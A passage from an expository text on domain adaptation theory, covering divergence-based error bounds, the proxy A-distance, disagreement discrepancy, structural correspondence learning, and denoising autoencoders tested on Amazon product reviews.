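The 2006 paper was about representations from the start. Let φ be a fixed feature map and let H now contain classifiers on feature vectors. The map turns the source distribution into a distribution over vectors, in which the probability of a set of vectors is the probability of all the inputs that φ sends there. The label of a vector is the average label of those inputs. The proof goes through unchanged, and all three terms now depend on φ:

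ε_T(h∘φ) ≤ ε_S(h∘φ) + ½ d_HΔH(φ(S), φ(T)) + λ_φ, where λ_φ = min_{h∈H} [ε_S(h∘φ) + ε_T(h∘φ)].

Ben-David and colleagues concluded in 2006 that a good representation makes both the source error and the divergence small, and they assumed that λ stays small for any reasonable φ. That assumption can fail, as in the extreme case of a φ that sends every review to the same vector. The divergence is then zero, but with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, every classifier is wrong half the time in both domains, so λ_φ is 1 and the bound is 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 150%.

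A less extreme φ might drop the words that name products and keep the words that express opinions. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about a kettle. A flexible classifier given the whole review can use "plot" and "kettle" to tell which is meant. If φ sends all reviews with "unpredictable" to one vector, any classifier gets them wrong in one domain or the other, and if they make up 4% of each domain, they add 4 points to λ_φ. The divergence still falls, because φ has dropped the words that identify the domain. Measuring the rise in λ_φ requires target labels.

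*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, points out that matching the input distributions cannot create labels where the source has no information about them. Methods that train φ to reduce only the source error and the divergence can therefore fail, because their objective does not limit λ_φ.

The theorem also assumes that φ was fixed in advance. If the same unlabelled reviews serve both to fit φ and to measure the divergence, the sampling term has to cover the choice of φ as well. Measuring the divergence on fresh reviews avoids this.

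### The proxy A-distance

Researchers estimate the divergence with a domain classifier like the one that supplies importance weights. They train it on equal numbers of source examples, labelled 0, and target examples, labelled 1, and measure its error e on held-out examples. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for a share t of the target examples and a share s of the source examples. Its error is e = ½[(1 − t) + s], so t − s = 1 − 2e, and twice that difference is the proxy A-distance:

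2(1 − 2e).

A domain classifier that does no better than chance gives 0, and a perfect one gives 2. The name comes from the A-distance, an earlier term for the H-divergence.

This proxy underestimates the divergence in the theorem for two reasons. First, the H-divergence requires the best domain classifier in H, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general. Researchers instead minimize a smooth substitute for the error, and the resulting classifier may separate the domains less well than the best one. Second, the theorem uses the HΔH-divergence, which is at least as large as the H-divergence whenever H contains a constant classifier. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge both points in their 2010 paper. Because a valid bound needs an overestimate of the divergence, putting the proxy into the theorem does not guarantee a bound on target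 error.

The 2006 paper used the proxy to compare three representations for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target was biomedical abstracts. The first representation was the original set of about 3 million binary features, and the second was a random projection of these features to 200 dimensions. The third, also with 200 dimensions, came from structural correspondence learning, which relates words in the two domains through features that are frequent in both.

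| Representation | Source training loss | Proxy A-distance | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning had both a low loss and a low distance, and it transferred best, as the bound would suggest. But the random projection had nearly the same distance and well over twice the error. The original features came within 4 points of the best result even though their distance was close to the maximum, corresponding to a domain classifier with 5% error. Three representations on one pair of domains are weak evidence that reducing the distance improved transfer. In the product-review experiments of 2011, the features that transferred best had a larger proxy A-distance than the raw words.

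### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose a domain classifier makes 20% errors. The proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2, and half of that is 0.6. If the source error is 10%, the bound on the target error is

0.10 + 0.60 + λ = 70% + λ.

Random guessing gives 50% error on a balanced set of reviews. Even with λ = 0, the bound falls below 50% only if the domain classifier is wrong more than 30% of the time. A classifier separating reviews of books from reviews of kitchen goods would be wrong far less often. The 70% figure is also optimistic, because it uses the proxy.

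The sampling term is worse. The 2010 experiments on product reviews used 1,600 features, so the VC dimension of a linear classifier is 1,601, and each domain had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 5,000 and 95% confidence,

4 √[(2 · 1,601 · ln 10,000 + ln 40) / 5,000] ≈ 9.7.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 9.7 plus three other terms is uninformative. Bringing this one term below 1 would take about 730,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, and bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 420 million. The paper's own lemma on sampling error would justify a constant of 2 instead of 4, but that only lowers the term from 9.7 to 4.9.

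Ben-David and colleagues knew that the bound was loose. They write that their data are "much too small" for it to give meaningful numerical results, and they use it to predict the shape of error curves. For that purpose they drop the sampling term, because the unlabelled samples are large, and they neglect λ. They argue that one universal sentiment classifier probably exists, with positive weights on all positive words and negative weights on all negative ones. This is plausible for reviews, but they did not measure λ, and they point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier.

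### Distance and error in product reviews

After these omissions, the bound predicts only the order of target errors, which should be higher for sources farther from the target. Blitzer and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and four other categories as sources. They measured distance as 1 minus the average training loss of a linear domain classifier, which runs from 0 for domains that look the same to 1 for domains it separates cleanly. The distances from clothing were 0.336 for kitchen goods, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books.

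The training set combined 2,500 source reviews with 1,000 labelled clothing reviews, so this was no longer unsupervised adaptation. More distant sources gave higher target error, which supports the theory's ordering of domains. The support is limited, because there were only four sources and one target, and any sensible measure of similarity would probably put kitchen goods closer to clothing than books are.

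### When source data stop helping

The same experiment addressed a practical question. A shop with some labelled clothing reviews and many labelled DVD reviews has to decide how much weight to give each. Blitzer and colleagues train a classifier to minimize

α · (target training error) + (1 − α) · (source training error)

and choose α by minimizing a simplified bound. With m_T target labels, m_S source labels, a complexity constant C and a measured distance A, it is

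f(α) = √[C (α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S)] + (1 − α) A.

The square root is the cost of having few labels, and the second term is the cost of learning from the wrong domain. Start from α = 1, which ignores the source. Shifting a small amount of weight w onto the source lowers the square root by about w√(C/m_T) and raises the other term by wA. The shift pays only if √(C/m_T) is larger than A, which means

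m_T < C/A².

With C = 1,600 and the DVD distance of 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews. Above it, the best α is 1 however many DVD reviews are available, because more DVD reviews reduce the noise in the source error but not the distance between the domains. The same formula gives about 2,600 labels for books and 14,200 for kitchen goods. Below the threshold, the best α depends on the number of labels from each domain, C and the distance. With 1,000 clothing labels and 2,500 DVD labels, the best weight on the clothing reviews is about 0.53, compared with 0.29 if every review counted equally.

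The existence of a threshold is more believable than the figure of 3,130. The simplified bound omits constants and a logarithm from the full theorem, and restoring them with A still at 0.715 raises the threshold above 300,000. Blitzer and colleagues used one value of C for all their curves, because a separate value for each would have let them place the minima wherever they liked. Their test with DVD reviews also stopped at 2,500 clothing labels, short of the predicted threshold. But in every case they plotted, the α that minimized the simplified bound gave low test error.

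### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the HΔH-divergence with a distance that works for any loss L:

disc_L(S,T) = max_{h,h′∈H} |E_S[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_T[L(h(x), h′(x))]|.

The discrepancy distance equals ½ d_HΔH for 0–1 classification error, but it also applies to regression and other losses. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the L1 distance gives an upper bound on it when the loss is bounded.

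The improvement for classification is in the estimation and in the other terms of the bound. Mansour and colleagues estimate the distance from samples using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the actual data. The VC dimension has to cover the worst possible data set, so the new estimate can be sharper. They also prove a different inequality. Let h_S* and h_T* be the best classifiers in H for the source and for the target. Then

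ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + disc(S,T) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*).

Suppose the same classifier h is best in both domains, with 10% error in each, and the discrepancy is 5%. The new bound on its target error is 10 + 0 + 5 + 0 = 15%. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 10 + 5 + 20 = 35%, because λ adds the unavoidable error of h in each domain to the source error already in the bound.

The older bound can also be the tighter one. Suppose h_S* has 0% error on the source and 10% on the target, while h_T* has 9% error on the target but disagrees with h_S* on 40% of source inputs. For h = h_S*, the older bound is at most 10% plus the discrepancy, and the newer one is 49% plus the discrepancy. Mansour and colleagues note that the two bounds are incomparable in general.

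They also derive a guarantee about the target drop for support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, comparing a model trained on source labels with the one the same algorithm would have learned from target labels. If the target rule belongs to the class and the two labelling rules agree on the source sample, the two models' losses on any single input differ by at most a constant times √(disc / regularization strength).

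This suggests weighting the source examples to minimize the discrepancy. When the inputs are points on a line and H contains thresholds, the optimal weight of each source point is the share of target points between it and the next source point. This reweighting has the same weakness as importance weighting. If some pair of classifiers disagrees exactly on a region that holds 30% of the target and no source examples, no choice of weights can bring the discrepancy below 0.3. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, also objects that reweighting the source can increase λ by an arbitrary amount, and nobody can observe the increase.

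### A bound for one classifier

The theorem holds for every classifier in H at once, including absurd ones that no training procedure would produce. A shop only wants to know about the classifier it has. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore fix h and vary only its opponent. They define the disagreement discrepancy as

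Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If one rule y* labels both domains, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) exactly. Since y* is unknown on the target, they train a substitute for it, called a critic, which is a linear classifier on the network's features or output scores. The critic learns to agree with h on the source and to disagree with it as much as possible on the target. They then assume that the critic h′ reaches at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels do, which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

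ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)].

With 5,000 held-out examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.039, compared with 9.7 in the older theorem. This term does not depend on VC dimension, because Rosenfeld and Garg measure one pair of classifiers on held-out data.

The bound was tested on 11 image data sets with pretrained networks and compared with methods that estimate the target error from unlabelled data without bounding it. "Coverage" is the share of shifts in which the true error did not exceed the predicted error. The table separates ordinary training from domain-adversarial training, which trains the features so that a classifier cannot tell the domains apart.

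| Method | Average gap, ordinary | Coverage, ordinary | Average gap, adversarial | Coverage, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence (an estimate) | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points | 18% |
| Bound, critic on output scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 9.4 points | 75% |
| Bound, critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |

A bound that is typically 15 points from the truth and almost never too low is useful. A hospital could use it to conclude that a model's error on a new scanner is probably below 30%, which the 2010 theorem could never show. Some of the slack comes from very small test sets. A few shifts had as few as 68 target images, and for those the sampling term alone is about 18 points at the 99% confidence that Rosenfeld and Garg used.

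The drawback is the assumption about the critic. Apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it for a new domain. They defend it by arguing that real labelling rules are not chosen to make a particular classifier do badly. The fall in coverage to 75% shows where the assumption fails. A critic with discrepancy Δ can also serve as a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so training that makes domain classifiers fail also keeps critics from reaching a high discrepancy, whatever the true labels are.

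### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly refined the critic. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, observe that where the domains overlap, the critic has to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on nearly identical target inputs. Training then produces a critic that disagrees with h more than necessary, which makes the bound too pessimistic. *ODD* uses a domain classifier to find the overlap and reduces the penalty for agreeing there. For a given critic, the bound is no tighter in theory, but Mishra and Liu report tighter bounds that remain reliable on several real data sets. They also derive the general form for domains with different labelling rules, where λ appears again as an extra term. They set λ to zero to compute the bound, as Rosenfeld and Garg did implicitly.

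*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) identifies a way the bound can instead be too low. Critics learn by minimizing a smooth surrogate for the disagreement discrepancy. If the surrogate is Bayes inconsistent, minimizing it need not produce the critic with the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. A critic that falls short makes the bound too low, so anyone relying on it may underestimate the target error.

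Stavropoulos improves the theorem itself, by removing the source-error term. His benchmark, the shift multiaccuracy error, is

SMAE(h) = sup_{f∈H} [ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f)].

It involves source labels and unlabelled target inputs only. The proof that it controls the target error takes one line. By the triangle inequality, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h, h*) + ε_T(h*), and adding and subtracting ε_S(h*) gives ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ. He then shows that a suitable training procedure, which may produce a randomized classifier, achieves

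ε_T(h) ≤ λ + disc_h(S,T) + a small error,

where disc_h is the largest increase in disagreement, from source to target, between h and any classifier in H. If the best classifier in H has 10% source error, the guarantee improves by about 10 points over what ordinary training gives. The improvement matters most when the domains are similar and the labels are noisy. It leaves λ in place, and λ is unavoidable in the worst case. The discrepancy can also be computationally intractable to estimate even for simple classes, so the theorem does not by itself supply a number for a deep network.

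## How denoising autoencoders learn features from unlabelled text

The theory assumes a feature map φ but gives no method for finding a good one. For text, an obvious source of features is which words occur together. "Thrilling" appears with "good" in book reviews, "sturdy" appears with "good" in kitchen reviews, and both pairs can be counted without labels. Some methods use these counts by training a model to predict the words common to both domains from all the other words. Denoising autoencoders instead delete part of each review and learn to restore it.

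### Predicting shared words from the rest

Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, started from a mistake by a part-of-speech tagger they had trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. The tagger labelled "signal" an adjective in the biomedical phrase "normal signal transduction". Elsewhere in the biomedical abstracts, "signal" comes before "required", "from" and "for". In the *Journal*, "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" come before the same three words, and the labelled sentences mark many such words as nouns. The three shared words therefore connect "signal" to words whose labels are known.

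Blitzer and colleagues call such connecting features pivots. A pivot has to be frequent in both domains and behave the same way in both. An example is "the next word is 'required'". The method has four steps:

1. Choose the pivots. For tagging, these were built from words that occur more than 50 times in each domain.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier on unlabelled sentences from both domains to predict whether the pivot is present. Its input leaves out any feature that would give away the answer, such as other features of the next word.
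3. Put the weight vectors of these classifiers side by side in a matrix W and apply the singular value decomposition, W = UDVᵀ. The first h columns of U become the rows of a matrix θ, which turns a raw input x into h new numbers, θx.
4. Train the tagger on the source labels, using x and θx together.

A word has a positive weight in a pivot's classifier if it tends to occur with that pivot. Words with similar weights across many pivots get similar values in θx, even if they never occur in the same domain. The decomposition compresses thousands of classifiers into the few directions that account for most of their variation. Blitzer and colleagues kept 25 directions for each type of feature and found that using 20 to 100 gave similar results. One direction separated nouns from adjectives in both domains. It put "investors" and "company", which occurred only in the *Journal*, on the same side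 as "receptors" and "mutation", which occurred only in the abstracts.

With about 40,000 labelled *Journal* sentences and 100,000 unlabelled sentences from each domain, accuracy on the abstracts rose from 87.9% to 88.9%. About 3,000 of the 13,000 test words did not appear in the labelled data, and accuracy on those rose from 68.4% to 72.0%. These words account for roughly four fifths of the overall gain, as one would expect if the new features link unknown words to known ones.

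Frequency alone is a poor way to choose pivots for sentiment, since "the" is frequent everywhere but doesn't indicate whether the customer is pleased. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) extended the method to product reviews in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. Ziser and Reichart (2016) describe the selection rule for reviews in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*. Of the words that are frequent in both domains, the rule keeps those with the highest mutual information with the source label, meaning those whose presence or absence reveals most about that label. "Great" and "excellent" are likely pivots under this rule.

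### Rebuilding a corrupted input

An autoencoder needs no pivots, because it predicts every word. It consists of an encoder, which maps the input x to a hidden vector y, and a decoder, which maps y back to a reconstruction z of the input. In the version that Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, describe,

y = s(Wx + b), z = s(W′y + b′),

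where s is the logistic function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For inputs made of zeros and ones, training usually minimizes the cross-entropy

L(x, z) = −Σ_k [x_k log z_k + (1 − x_k) log(1 − z_k)].

If a review contains "good", a decoder output of 0.9 for that word adds 0.11 to the reconstruction loss, while an output of 0.1 adds 2.3. After training, researchers discard the decoder and use the encoder's output, y, as the features.

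When y has at least as many components as x, the network can reach a low error by copying its input, without learning how words relate. The traditional remedy is to make y smaller than x. With a linear encoder and decoder and squared error, this recovers the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

Vincent and colleagues instead damage the input. For each example, they set a fixed share of the components, chosen at random, to 0 and feed the damaged copy x̃ to the encoder. They still measure the error against the undamaged x. Copying x̃ would get every deleted word wrong, so the network has to infer the deleted words from those that remain. The hidden vector can therefore be as large as the input, or larger, without the network learning to copy.

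The method assumes that the input is redundant enough for part of it to suggest the rest. Reviews are often redundant, since a happy customer may write "love", "perfect" and "good" in the same paragraph. Chen and colleagues add that deleting words imitates the way a review may lack a typical word of praise because of its author's style or its domain.

The effect of corrupting the input depends on how much of it is corrupted. Training with a small amount of added noise is equivalent to ordinary regularization, which makes the learned function smoother. Deleting a large part of the input is a different task, and Vincent and colleagues report that it produced gains that autoencoders with ordinary weight penalties did not match.

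The method also has a geometric interpretation. Real inputs occupy a small region of the space of all possible vectors. Corrupting an input usually moves it out of that region, and the network learns to move it back. For example, a review that contains "sturdy" but no other praise is unusual, so the network moves it towards ordinary reviews that contain both "sturdy" and "good".

To stack denoising autoencoders, a researcher trains the first, runs the undamaged reviews through it, and trains a second to reconstruct the resulting vectors from damaged copies. Each layer minimizes only its own reconstruction error. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) call this local training in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*. In the 2008 paper, the researchers used the stack's weights to initialize a network, which they then fine-tuned with labels.

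### The protocol for product reviews

Glorot and colleagues stopped before that last adjustment and used the output of the stack as fixed features. They hoped the hidden units would represent ideas such as product quality, price and customer service, which reviewers express in different words in different domains.

The input is a 0/1 vector marking which of the 5,000 most frequent words and word pairs appear in a review, so a word that occurs five times counts the same as a word that occurs once. In the first layer, each 1 turns into 0 with probability P, and zeros stay unchanged. Glorot and colleagues tried seven values of P from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0.8. At that rate, a review containing 60 of the 5,000 terms keeps about 12, and the network has to restore the other 48. They also tried turning some zeros into ones, which did not help.

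The hidden layer works best with 5,000 units, the largest size tested. Each unit is a rectifier, which outputs max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs. Many of these outputs are exactly zero, and such sparse vectors suit a linear classifier and take less memory. The first layer's decoder uses the logistic function instead, because a rectifier that outputs 0 when the target is 1 has a gradient of zero, so training could not correct the error.

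Because the input to the upper layers is no longer binary, Glorot and colleagues add normally distributed noise to it. They add the noise before the rectifier so that the vectors stay sparse. They replace the decoder's logistic function with log(1 + eᵃ), a smooth version of the rectifier, and use squared error as the loss. They train one layer at a time, then fit a linear support vector machine to the transformed source reviews.

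The autoencoder learns from every available domain, so a transfer from books to kitchen goods also draws on reviews of DVDs and electronics. Glorot and colleagues found that this version transferred better than one trained on the two domains alone. A likely reason is that the additional reviews contain more of the words that appear alongside "sturdy" and link it to other praise. The features also need to be learned only once for all pairs of domains, which matters when there are 22 domains and training is slow.

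### Solving for the weights directly

Training was slow for two reasons. Gradient descent had to pass over many damaged copies of the reviews, and researchers had to repeat it for each combination of settings. Chen and colleagues removed most of this work by making each layer linear. One matrix W maps the damaged review straight to a reconstruction, with no hidden layer, and minimizes

(1/2n) Σ_i ‖x_i − W x̃_i‖²,

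where n is the number of reviews. The best W depends on which words the random deletions happened to remove. Averaging over m damaged copies of each review reduces this dependence, and Chen and colleagues showed that the limit of infinitely many copies has an exact solution that requires no copies at all.

Chen, Weinberger and colleagues (2015), in *Marginalizing Stacked Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, give a shorter derivation that starts from the expected loss. For one review, the expected squared error is

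‖x‖² − 2 xᵀW E[x̃] + trace(W E[x̃x̃ᵀ] Wᵀ).

Summing over reviews and setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W Σ E[x̃x̃ᵀ] = Σ x E[x̃]ᵀ, and therefore

W = E[P] E[Q]⁻¹, with E[P] = Σ_i x_i E[x̃_i]ᵀ and E[Q] = Σ_i E[x̃_i x̃_iᵀ].

Both matrices follow from a table of counts. Let S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, so that for binary vectors S_αβ is the number of reviews that contain both word α and word β, and S_αα is the number that contain α. If each word disappears with probability p, it survives with probability 1 − p, and two different words both survive with probability (1 − p)². This gives

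E[P]_αβ = (1 − p) S_αβ,

E[Q]_αβ = (1 − p)² S_αβ when α ≠ β, and (1 − p) S_αα when α = β.

Multiplying out W E[Q] = E[P] and dividing by 1 − p gives one equation for every pair of words α and β:

W_αβ S_ββ + (1 − p) Σ_{γ≠β} W_αγ S_γβ = S_αβ.

Row α of W contains the weights used to reconstruct word α. If no words are deleted (p = 0), the identity matrix solves every equation, so the model can copy its input. If p > 0, the identity matrix no longer solves the equation for any word that appears with another.

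The effect of p is easier to see in another form of the loss. The expected squared error, summed over all reviews, equals

Σ_i ‖x_i − (1 − p) W x_i‖² + p(1 − p) Σ_αβ W_αβ² S_ββ.

The second part of the loss is a penalty on the squared weights. Spreading a given total weight evenly over two equally common words halves this penalty, so the solution reconstructs a word from the words it occurs with as well as from itself.

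The rest of the method follows the older one. Chen and colleagues apply tanh to the output, so that a layer computes h = tanh(Wx), and use h as the input to the next layer, for which they solve a new W. They found that stacking helped even without tanh, and that adding tanh helped a good deal more. The original autoencoder trains the weights with the nonlinear function in place, whereas this method applies tanh only after solving for W, which keeps each layer exactly solvable but makes it less expressive.

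The classifier receives the raw words and the outputs of all layers, joined into one vector. With a 5,000-word vocabulary and five layers, that is 30,000 features. The only settings are p and the number of layers. Solving for W takes time proportional to the cube of the vocabulary size, so for larger vocabularies Chen and colleagues split the words at random into groups, reconstruct only the 5,000 most frequent words from each group, and average the results.

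### An example with eight reviews

Consider an example with two reviews each of {good, thrilling}, {good, sturdy}, {bad, dull} and {bad, flimsy}. The reviews with "thrilling" and "dull" are about books, and those with "sturdy" and "flimsy" are about kitchen goods. Each word has probability p = 1/2 of being removed. Chen and colleagues also add a bias term, a constant feature that is never removed, but this example omits it.

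"Good" occurs in four reviews and "thrilling" and "sturdy" in two each. "Good" appears with each of them twice, and they never appear together. Let a, b and c be the weights of "good", "thrilling" and "sturdy" in the row that rebuilds "good". The equations are

- 4a + b + c = 4,
- a + 2b = 2,
- a + 2c = 2.

The solution is a = b = c = 2/3. In the row that rebuilds "bad", the weight of "sturdy" is 0, because "sturdy" never occurs in a review with "bad" or with any of its companions. The other rows follow in the same way:

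| Rebuilt word | Weight of "good" | Weight of "thrilling" | Weight of "sturdy" | Weight of "bad", "dull", "flimsy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| thrilling | 1/3 | 5/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| sturdy | 1/3 | −1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 each |

The figure 2/3 can be checked by hand. If "good" and "sturdy" both survive, the reconstruction of "good" is 4/3, which is too high. If only one survives, it is 2/3, which is too low, and if neither does, it is 0 whatever the weights. Exactly one word survives twice as often as both do, so 2/3 is the best compromise. For this data, the best weight at deletion rate p is 1/(2 − p), which gives 0.83 at the rate of 0.8 that Glorot and colleagues usually preferred.

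A classifier trained on raw words from only the book reviews learns positive weights for "good" and "thrilling" and negative weights for "bad" and "dull", while the weight for "sturdy" stays at zero. A kitchen review that contains only "sturdy" therefore gets a score of 0, which favours neither label.

After the transformation, leaving tanh aside for simplicity, a positive book review has the value 4/3 for "good", 7/6 for "thrilling" and 1/6 for "sturdy". A negative one has the same values for "bad", "dull" and "flimsy". A linear support vector machine trained on these two kinds of review weights the features in proportion to the difference between them. The review that contains only "sturdy" becomes 2/3 for "good", −1/6 for "thrilling" and 5/6 for "sturdy", so its score is

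(4/3)(2/3) − (7/6)(1/6) + (1/6)(5/6) = 5/6,

which is positive. With tanh, the score is about 0.48, still positive.

Most of this score comes from the "good" feature, which the kitchen review now has although it does not contain the word. A smaller part comes from the "sturdy" feature, which has the value 1/6 in a positive book review that does not contain that word either. The classifier can therefore learn a weight for a word that never occurs in its labelled data, which solves the "energy efficient" problem that reweighting could not.

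The weight of −1/6 shows a limit of a single layer. Since "sturdy" and "thrilling" never occur together, the presence of "sturdy" counts as evidence against "thrilling" given "good", and the review that contains only "sturdy" gets a negative value for "thrilling". A second layer, computed in the same way with p = 1/2, raises that value from −0.17 to +0.08. The first layer's output has nonzero values for both "thrilling" and "sturdy" in every positive review, so the second layer can connect words that never occur together but both occur with a third word.

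If two words always occurred together, such as "energy" and "efficient" in a small collection, each would have weights of 2/3 on both, and their output features would be identical. More generally, *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (2018) shows that well-tuned noise lets a linear denoising autoencoder ignore directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

### What the features assume

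Both the pivots and the closed-form solution use only co-occurrence. The 2015 paper compares the two and notes that a single layer yields a feature space similar to that of structural correspondence learning, in similar computing time. The autoencoder rebuilds all words instead of selected ones, so it doesn't need a list of pivots, which can be hard to identify. But it also uses capacity on words that are irrelevant to the task, because rebuilding "lid" from "saucepan" reduces the error as much as rebuilding "good" from "sturdy".

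Ziser and Reichart combine the two approaches. Their network encodes the non-pivot words into a hidden vector, like an autoencoder, but decodes only the pivots. A second version fixes the decoder's weights in advance, using word vectors learned from a large text collection. "Great" and "excellent" have similar vectors there, so reviews that contain either pivot tend to get similar hidden vectors. Ramponi and Plank object that the basic network's vector for a text does not depend on context. They also say that the features learned by autoencoders for adaptation in general use no linguistic information. In the product-review versions, the input records word order only within pairs of adjacent words.

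All of these methods assume that words which occur together indicate the same label, and that they do so in both domains. For example, they assume that "sturdy" is praise because it appears beside "good", and that "good" is praise for saucepans as well as novels. Blitzer and colleagues explicitly require this of pivots. Autoencoders rely on it implicitly, since their training never uses labels.

Suppose the shared word is "long". Book reviewers write {long, dull} to complain, and buyers of electronics write {long, rechargeable} to praise a battery. With two reviews of each kind, the counts match those for "good", "thrilling" and "sturdy", so the row that rebuilds "long" gives "rechargeable" a weight of 2/3. A classifier trained on book reviews learns to treat "long" as a complaint. It then gives a negative score to a review that contains only "rechargeable", although the customer is pleased.

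A classifier trained on the raw words would also misjudge reviews that contain "long", but it would give "rechargeable" a score of 0. The learned features spread the error from "long" to words that occur with it, including words that the raw classifier ignored. Selecting pivots by mutual information does not prevent this, because it uses only source labels, and "long" is a good indicator of complaints in the source.

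The premise can also fail when a shared word keeps its meaning. If kitchen reviewers write "looks good but flimsy" and never use "bad" beside "flimsy", then "flimsy" gets a weight of 2/3 in the row for "good" and 0 in the row for "bad". A classifier trained on book reviews then treats "flimsy" as praise. In a large collection, "flimsy" will appear beside both words, and its weights will reflect how often it appears with each, so occasional sentences like this do little harm. A consistent pattern of them is a bigger problem, and it cannot be detected from unlabelled reviews.

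Finally, the domains need to share words. If the source reviews are in English and the target reviews are in German, almost no word occurs in both, so counting co-occurrences cannot link "sturdy" to its German equivalent.

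## The product-review experiments

Most tests of denoising features for domain adaptation have used the same collection of Amazon reviews. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira gathered it for their 2007 extension of structural correspondence learning, and researchers still use it.

### The reviews

The full collection has more than 340,000 reviews of 25 types of product. Chen and colleagues use the star ratings as labels, counting a review with more than three stars as positive and all others as negative. The domains differ greatly in size and class balance. Glorot and colleagues dropped three tiny ones, leaving 22 domains and 462 ordered pairs of source and target. Music has 10,625 labelled training reviews and 88,865 unlabelled ones, whereas automotive products have 362 and 218. Only 8% of the music training reviews are negative, compared with 38% for software.

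A smaller release removes these differences. It covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive, 1,000 negative and a few thousand unlabelled reviews of each. The four domains give 12 transfer tasks, and this balanced set became the standard benchmark. Glorot and colleagues trained on 1,600 labelled reviews from the source and tested on 400 from the target. With 400 test reviews, an error of 17% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a small lead on a single task could easily be due to chance.

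### Error rates

The baseline is again the linear classifier on raw words, here trained on source labels. The last column shows the share of the baseline's errors that each method removes.

| Data | Method | Mean transfer error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 domains, Glorot and colleagues | Baseline | 24.3% | |
| | Spectral feature alignment | 21.3% | 12% |
| | SDA, one layer | 16.7% | 31% |
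| 22 domains, Glorot and colleagues | Baseline | 14.5% | |
| | Supervised network | 13.9% | 4% |
| | SDA, one layer | 11.5% | 21% |
| | SDA, three layers | 10.9% | 25% |
| 20 domains, Chen and colleagues | Baseline | 13.93% | |
| | mSDA, one layer | 11.50% | 17% |
| | SDA, one layer | 10.50% | 25% |
| | mSDA, three layers | 10.47% | 25% |
| | mSDA, five layers | 10.33% | 26% |

Spectral feature alignment, a method from 2010, uses words common to both domains to group the words specific to each. On the balanced set, SDA had the lowest error on 11 of the 12 tasks, and its lead was statistically significant on eight. The exception was transfer from kitchen appliances to electronics, where structural correspondence learning did slightly better.

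The errors on the 22 domains look lower mainly because most of those reviews are positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time on the balanced set. On average across the 22 domains, 18.9% of training reviews are negative, so the same classifier would be wrong about 19% of the time. The baseline makes only 23% fewer errors than that classifier, and three layers of SDA make 42% fewer. On music reviews, a classifier with 10.9% error would do worse than one that always answered "positive".

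Chen and colleagues also removed the domains with fewer than 1,000 reviews, which left 20 domains and 380 tasks. That changes the baseline, so their error rates are not directly comparable with those from 2011. With one layer each, SDA beat mSDA by a full point, which they attribute to mSDA's lack of a hidden layer. Three layers of mSDA closed the gap, but Chen and colleagues could obtain only a one-layer version of the SDA code. Three layers of SDA had beaten one by 0.6 points in 2011, so a deeper SDA might still have been ahead.

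The difference in speed is much clearer. On the 20 domains, SDA took more than two days to train on a desktop computer, compared with about five minutes for one layer of mSDA and 14 minutes for three. On the balanced set, SDA took more than five hours, while five layers of mSDA took less than two minutes.

### What the controls rule out

Unlike the baseline, SDA is nonlinear, uses unlabelled reviews, and learns from domains other than the source and target. Some of the other methods in these experiments help to separate the effects of these differences.

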